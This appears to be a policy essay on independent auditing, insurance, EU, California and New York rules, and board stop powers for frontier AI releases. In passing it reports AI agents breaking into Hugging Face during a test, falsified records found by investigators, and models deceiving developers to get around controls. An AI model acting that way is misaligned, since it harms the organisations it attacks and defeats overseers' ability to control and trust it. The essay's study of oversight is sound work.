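*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of whole companies, not just of models. Auditors would examine security, models used only by staff and how leaders make safety decisions. With secure access to confidential material, they would check whether the company's claims are true and whether it follows its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

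The proposal sets four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice and would be the minimum for advanced AI. Level 2, a near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access and relies less on what the company tells the auditor. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do audits at levels 3 and 4.

Several parts of the plan address the incentives that corrupted the Gujarat audits. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. Standard contracts would stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. Companies could correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees US accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so a careless report would put the auditor's future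 work at risk.

In their summary of the plan, Brundage and colleagues say only that alternatives to having the company pay need urgent study. The Gujarat results suggest making such alternatives a priority, but not relying on them alone. Some of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and could gain business from the plan, so it is worth examining the details carefully. The evidence from Gujarat, however, comes from people with no such interest.

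### Proposals for compulsory insurance

An insurer must pay for accidents, so it has a financial reason to find a customer's problems and estimate how likely an accident is. Trout explains that insurers can inspect a customer, charge more for greater risk, require safety measures, leave the customer to bear part of any loss, or refuse coverage.

In the earlier worked example, 28 days of testing cost $140 million and cut the expected harm from $400 million to about $100 million. Suppose the law makes the company liable for all the harm, and an insurer covers it for a premium equal to the expected loss. If the insurer can verify the tests, testing saves the company about $300 million in premiums, well above what it cost. Without verification, the premium is the same whether or not the company tests, so the company has no financial reason to do so.

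The second outcome is an example of moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else will pay for the damage. Insurance can therefore make safety worse unless the insurer has reliable information, which requires something like an audit. Trout acknowledges that insurers have also failed by underpricing risks to win customers and by encouraging box-ticking or the hiding of information.

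To avoid some of these failures, Trout would require insurance only for catastrophic risks and would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Trout would forbid a pure captive, an insurer owned by the one company it covers, because the risk would stay with the same owner. Members of a mutual would help pay for one another's disasters, so each would have a reason to object to a reckless member. But they would also all benefit from low premiums, and might agree on lenient inspections. The largest catastrophes could still exceed the insurer's funds as well as the developer's.

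### Objections to independent evaluation

One practical objection is that few people can do this work. METR competes with AI companies for staff, its founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. The three investigators at OpenAI had so much to read that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found it unreliable and too ready to accept the agents' own view of events.

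In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to join the reformed system than it could use. Random assignment would mean little for AI if only two or three organisations could do the audits, but a regulator or industry body could still choose the evaluator in place of the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works, and this would suit AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would let small specialist groups work together and would expand the supply of auditors through accreditation. Until there are more auditors, it makes sense to reserve the deepest audits for the few most advanced developers.

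Companies also have a legitimate concern about trade secrets, since a leaked training method could help a rival and a leaked security flaw could help an attacker. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and to security testers who try to break into their systems.

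The need for secrecy justifies limiting who sees the evidence, but it doesn't require letting the company make the final decision about what the public learns. An evaluator could give the full report to the board and a regulator and publish a shorter version. An outside arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. Some delay in publishing would be reasonable while a company fixes a dangerous flaw.

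The lack of an agreed standard is harder to overcome. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and two teams could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. No instrument measures whether a model is aligned, and Apollo Research could conclude little from the good behaviour of either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be risky when nobody knows the right answer, because they might learn to agree with whoever checks them.

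Many useful facts don't depend on such a standard. An auditor can establish which version of a model the company tested, how many days the tests took, whether a score can be reproduced and whether anyone overruled the testers. Knowing these facts would have settled much of the argument over GPT-4o. Accuracy bonuses could at first reward auditors for getting these facts right, while evaluators give their opinions on alignment separately and explain their reasoning.

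Even a well-paid evaluator with clear standards may hold back if it needs the company's permission for its next investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal for companies to log cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth. If companies agreed in advance which incidents would trigger an investigation, they could not decide case by case whether to invite anyone. They could still abandon the agreement later. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, argued that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies volunteering access. A legal right of access would protect an evaluator better, as long as the company could not switch evaluators after a critical report.

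## Legal duties and stop powers

OpenAI's outside evaluators could stay only as long as the company wanted them, and executives can rewrite their company's safety framework when it becomes inconvenient. Laws and powers held by people other than the executives are harder to set aside as a launch date approaches. As of December 2026, the European Union and California have laws in force that affect release reviews, and New York's takes effect in January. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given some authority over safety to people who do not run the business. But a company can normally release a model without approval from anyone outside it.

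### The European Union's rules on testing

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. Companies that provide the most advanced ones must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or loss of control. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can demand documents and access to models for testing, and order companies to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

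The Act states the duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out a detailed way to meet them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page contains the Code's part on systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a company that hasn't signed must comply some other way.

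Unusually, the Code gives a figure for testing time. It says testers should have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". OpenAI staff compressed their tests of GPT-4o into one week, about a quarter of that time. But the figure is only an example, so a company can argue that a particular test needs less.

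Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the company has already assessed or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The company chooses the evaluators but must explain its choice to the AI Office. They must be financially independent of the company and outside its control, and they too should get adequate time. Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra look short by this standard, though that does not show that OpenAI's own testers were rushed.

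The Code gives some protection against pressure from above. To meet its duty to assign responsibility for risk, a company can, among other things, give the job of monitoring risk to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. The Code mentions incentives for staff to assess risk without bias only as one example of a healthy culture. A company could therefore separate these senior roles and still tie testers' bonuses to the launch.

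Under the Code, a company may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin in case tests understate what the model can do. This puts the burden of proof on the company. But the company also writes the criteria and decides whether the model meets them, so the rule is much better at preventing companies from skipping an assessment than at preventing overly optimistic ones.

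The AI Office receives a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. The report covers the reasons for going ahead and the resources that testers had, which should reveal a rushed test. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and have up to 15 more business days to send the full one. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead but not the testers' resources, so the AI Office might not learn of a rushed test until three weeks after the launch.

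Enforcement also depends on having enough staff to read these reports. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a later report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

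### Models that nobody outside can buy

The Hugging Face intrusion happened during a test, and OpenAI never planned to sell the research model that did most of the damage. It is doubtful whether the AI Act covers such a model. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The chapter *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives arguments on both sides and leaves the question open.

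The Code's wording is broader than that definition. Its rule on acceptable risk covers development and use as well as sale, and companies should run lighter tests throughout a model's life. But the full assessment and the report to the AI Office are tied to a model going on the market, which may never happen if a company keeps its best model for its own researchers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. It has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that broke into other organisations, because it found the documents they had supplied voluntarily insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports this, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and adds that some lawyers think the research exemption places testing outside the rules. If they are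 right, the EU's rules would not apply while a model is being tested, which is when OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue.

The rules on reporting incidents have a similar weakness. Companies that follow the Code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to do so, but that it may not require companies to report similar incidents in future.

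The five-day period also starts only when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. OpenAI took about a week to discover that, and the deadline would not have made the company look sooner. The alert of 27 June might have counted as a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation that could have become a serious incident. A near miss can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework, but the Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss alone to the AI Office.

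### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 and reproduced as enacted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must write and publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators took part.

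Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, by trusting companies to design their own precautions and giving government the means to check their claims. Some of the contributors have since joined OpenAI or Anthropic, but the group also wants California to build its capacity for evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents.

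SB 53 works well against a company that quietly ignores its own framework or misleads the public about it, but does much less about one that openly adopts a weaker framework. A company that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published its reasons when it dropped its pledge in February 2026, which is all the law requires. The law also sets no minimum testing time, so a hurried test is lawful if the company's framework allows it.

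California's text is clearer than the EU's on internal use. A framework must cover the risks of models that only staff use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of these risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. They could show officials that a company had noticed a danger, but a quarterly summary would rarely arrive in time to affect a decision about a test already running.

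Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke the deception. The falsified records that METR's investigators found might qualify on that ground, but the break-in at Hugging Face probably would not by itself.

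The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In the worked example of the incentive to test less, one day of delay cost the company $5 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals the cost of about five hours of delay.

### Protection for employees who report danger

SB 53's rules for employees may have more effect than its fines. A company cannot punish staff who work on the risk of critical incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law. These staff can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported the problem and share the reports with directors every quarter.

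The law also shifts the burden of proof in court. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. Several Boeing employees believed they had been denied a raise for speaking up, which is very hard to prove when managers can point to other reasons. Under California's rule, the company would bear most of the burden of proof in such a case.

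Luskin (2025) welcomed the protected channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights but thought the law fell short on whistleblowing. The special protection covers only staff whose job involves these risks, so it might not have covered the employee who told an OpenAI director about the unapproved test in India. Other staff would depend on California's general whistleblower law. The list of people staff may report to does not include journalists, although much of what the public knows about the GPT-4o tests came from people who spoke to reporters.

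In the EU, people who work with AI providers can report concerns through a confidential Whistleblower Tool, which the AI Office launched with its new powers. Companies that follow the Code should not retaliate against them, but the Code lists non-retaliation, too, only as an example of a healthy culture. The experts who led the drafting had warned that the legal protections were limited. A secure website also does little to protect people if the company can guess who used it.

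### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed its final version on 27 March 2026. Much like California's law, it requires companies to publish safety protocols, but it gives them 72 hours to disclose an incident rather than California's 15 days, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules, which could in principle include a minimum testing time, depending on how broadly the office reads its powers.

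MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection, which earlier drafts had included, from the final law. The version signed in December set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and gave private citizens no right to sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. New York's law will therefore do more to speed up the reporting of accidents than to protect people who try to prevent them.

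Illinois has also enacted a law, which Huxiu describes as requiring a yearly third-party audit. Such an audit cannot delay a launch, but the auditor could discover afterwards that executives had overruled their testers.

There is still no federal standard. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the draft and a safety group's complaint that it did too little. Trahan had earlier asked OpenAI who could veto a release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a September Senate draft would also override state laws, but would give companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. That would create a stop authority outside the company. *What the Blue Wave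 Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says the November elections could bring a federal standard. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal law could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now.

### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

Directors can act faster than a regulator, and at OpenAI some of them can stop a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object if it met certain conditions. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), citing the Delaware attorney general's statement, reported that a Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a new product.

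The committee is only partly independent of the business. Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be people who do not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The other members may sit on both boards. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant governance changes, which makes it harder to weaken the committee quietly before a difficult launch.

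The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, considers this the most important of 20 concessions. The rule would stop a director from arguing openly that a delay would hurt the share price. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and a director could sincerely argue that this requires staying ahead of less careful rivals. The rule therefore blocks pressure from investors more effectively than pressure from competitors.

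A power to stop releases is also useless to directors who don't know there is a problem. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, but those leaders may be the people who want to launch.

It is unclear whether the committee has ever stopped anything. In 2025, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra the following year, but the Associated Press did not report who made that decision. A committee that never uses its power may still have influence, since executives might avoid proposing a release they expect it to refuse, but outsiders cannot distinguish it from a committee that approves everything.

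Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power over who runs the company than over any single release. The trustees elect their own successors and can choose a majority of Anthropic's board. In 2025, for example, they appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. The Trust normally sees a Risk Report only after the chief executive has approved it. It is unclear whether the Trust has ever requested an outside review or used its veto over decisions that rely heavily on what rivals are doing. Replacing directors is a strong sanction for a pattern of bad decisions, but it takes too long to affect a launch planned for the same week.

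### Written dissent

A less demanding safeguard would be a written dissent rule, which would make objections harder to ignore. Any member of the review team could file an objection stating what is wrong and what evidence would settle the matter. The person who signs off the release would have to answer in writing, with reasons, before the launch. The objection and the answer would then go to the board together, unedited by the managers in between.

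On the night before the Challenger launch, NASA asked Thiokol to put its recommendation to launch in writing but did not ask for the engineers' case against launching. Lawrence Mulloy could not have kept the matter at his own level if a rule had sent the engineers' objections automatically to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager. Such a rule would also have suited the testers who were uneasy about OpenAI's flattery update, because they would not have needed a score to back up an objection.

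Written dissent does not give staff the power to stop a launch, so an executive can still dismiss a careful objection in two sentences and proceed on time. But the answer would carry the executive's name, and a board or court could read it later, which gives the executive a personal reason to consider the objection carefully. Staff might file so many objections to protect themselves that nobody reads them. Limiting written dissent to people who worked on the review, and asking each to name the evidence that would change their mind, should keep the number manageable. Objectors also need protection from retaliation, or nobody will file.

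### Three days before launch

In a hypothetical case, a tester has had a new model for seven business days, and the launch is three business days away. She finds that a patient user can sometimes get the model to help with a step in making a biological weapon. She doesn't know how often this works and asks for a two-week delay, which would bring testing to the Code's 20 business days. The executives want to keep the launch date.

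| Arrangement | What happens to her objection | Can the launch go ahead on time? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Act and Code | Executives must judge the risk acceptable, allowing for the unfinished tests, and give the AI Office their reasons. She can contact the AI Office in confidence | Yes, if they judge the risk acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | She can use the anonymous channel or go to the attorney general | Yes, unless the company's own framework requires the missing tests |
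| New York's RAISE Act, from January | The company must follow similar transparency rules, but the Act gives her no protection of its own | Yes |
| OpenAI's committee | It can stop the launch if it hears of the objection in time | Yes, unless the committee acts |
| Anthropic's trust | It normally hears of the decision after the chief executive has made it | Yes, unless the case relies heavily on rivals and the trust refuses |
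| Written dissent | The executive who signs off must answer her, and the board receives both documents | Yes, once the executive has answered |

None of these arrangements guarantees her the two weeks. In California, she may not be sure that she is protected, because she needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific danger of catastrophe or that the company is breaking the law, and a half-finished test may not give her that. Her position is much stronger if the framework promises the missing tests, because releasing the model without them would break the law. But the company might change the framework that week and explain the change after the launch, since it has 30 days to publish it. A court might not accept this, because the law also requires companies to follow the framework they have published.

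California's and the EU's fines give executives very different incentives. At $5 million a day, the two-week delay costs $70 million. California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, so the fine alone would never justify the delay. For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum is about $600 million, so the delay pays for itself if it avoids a 12% chance of that fine. Executives may well put the chance lower, because the AI Office has only just begun to use its powers. They could also contest a fine, because the Code's 20 days are only an example and the Code is voluntary.

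Her best hope is probably OpenAI's committee combined with written dissent. The committee can delay a launch, and the dissent rule would make sure it knew when there was a reason to. A stricter rule could suspend the launch automatically until the committee had read the objection. This might take a day or two if the committee can meet at short notice, and the threat of suspension would encourage executives to start testing earlier.

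### Box-ticking, obsolescence and foreign rivals

A company can comply with a fixed rule without serving its purpose. If the law required 20 days of testing, a company could run easy tests for 20 days and claim to have done its duty, much as Boeing and the FAA could say that the 737 MAX's certification had followed the rules. The Code partly guards against this by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and a serious attempt to bring out everything a model can do. The risk of box-ticking is a good reason not to rely on a minimum testing period alone, but a weaker reason to have none, since GPT-4o's testers would have been better off with 20 days than with a week, even if some companies would have wasted the time.

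Rules can also go out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track, so regulation should start with compulsory transparency. One example is already in the AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had about five to 15 companies in mind, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. They wanted the Code reviewed roughly every two years.

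Technical thresholds seem to become outdated much faster than rules about who decides and who must be told. A duty to pass an objection to the board would have made sense at NASA in 1986 and still makes sense today. Testing time falls in between, so a sensible rule would let a company go below 20 days if it showed in advance that its faster tests catch what the slower ones caught. The Code already lets companies skip some work on models that are no riskier than earlier ones.

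Rules that apply to everyone who sells in a market are less likely to hold back a careful country's own companies while rivals elsewhere carry on. The AI Act covers any company that offers its model in the EU, and the AI Office sent its first requests to providers around the world. Such rules can also relieve the pressure described in the race model, because a company that waits four weeks knows that its competitors in that market must wait too.

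The argument is stronger for models that stay inside a company or that a developer never offers in Europe. A rule in one jurisdiction then slows only the developers it covers, and how much safety improves depends on how far ahead they are. But most of these rules cause little delay. Telling the board about an objection takes hours, and protecting the person who raised it takes no time. Even a full 20 business days is only about as long as the time between OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 and the model's release.
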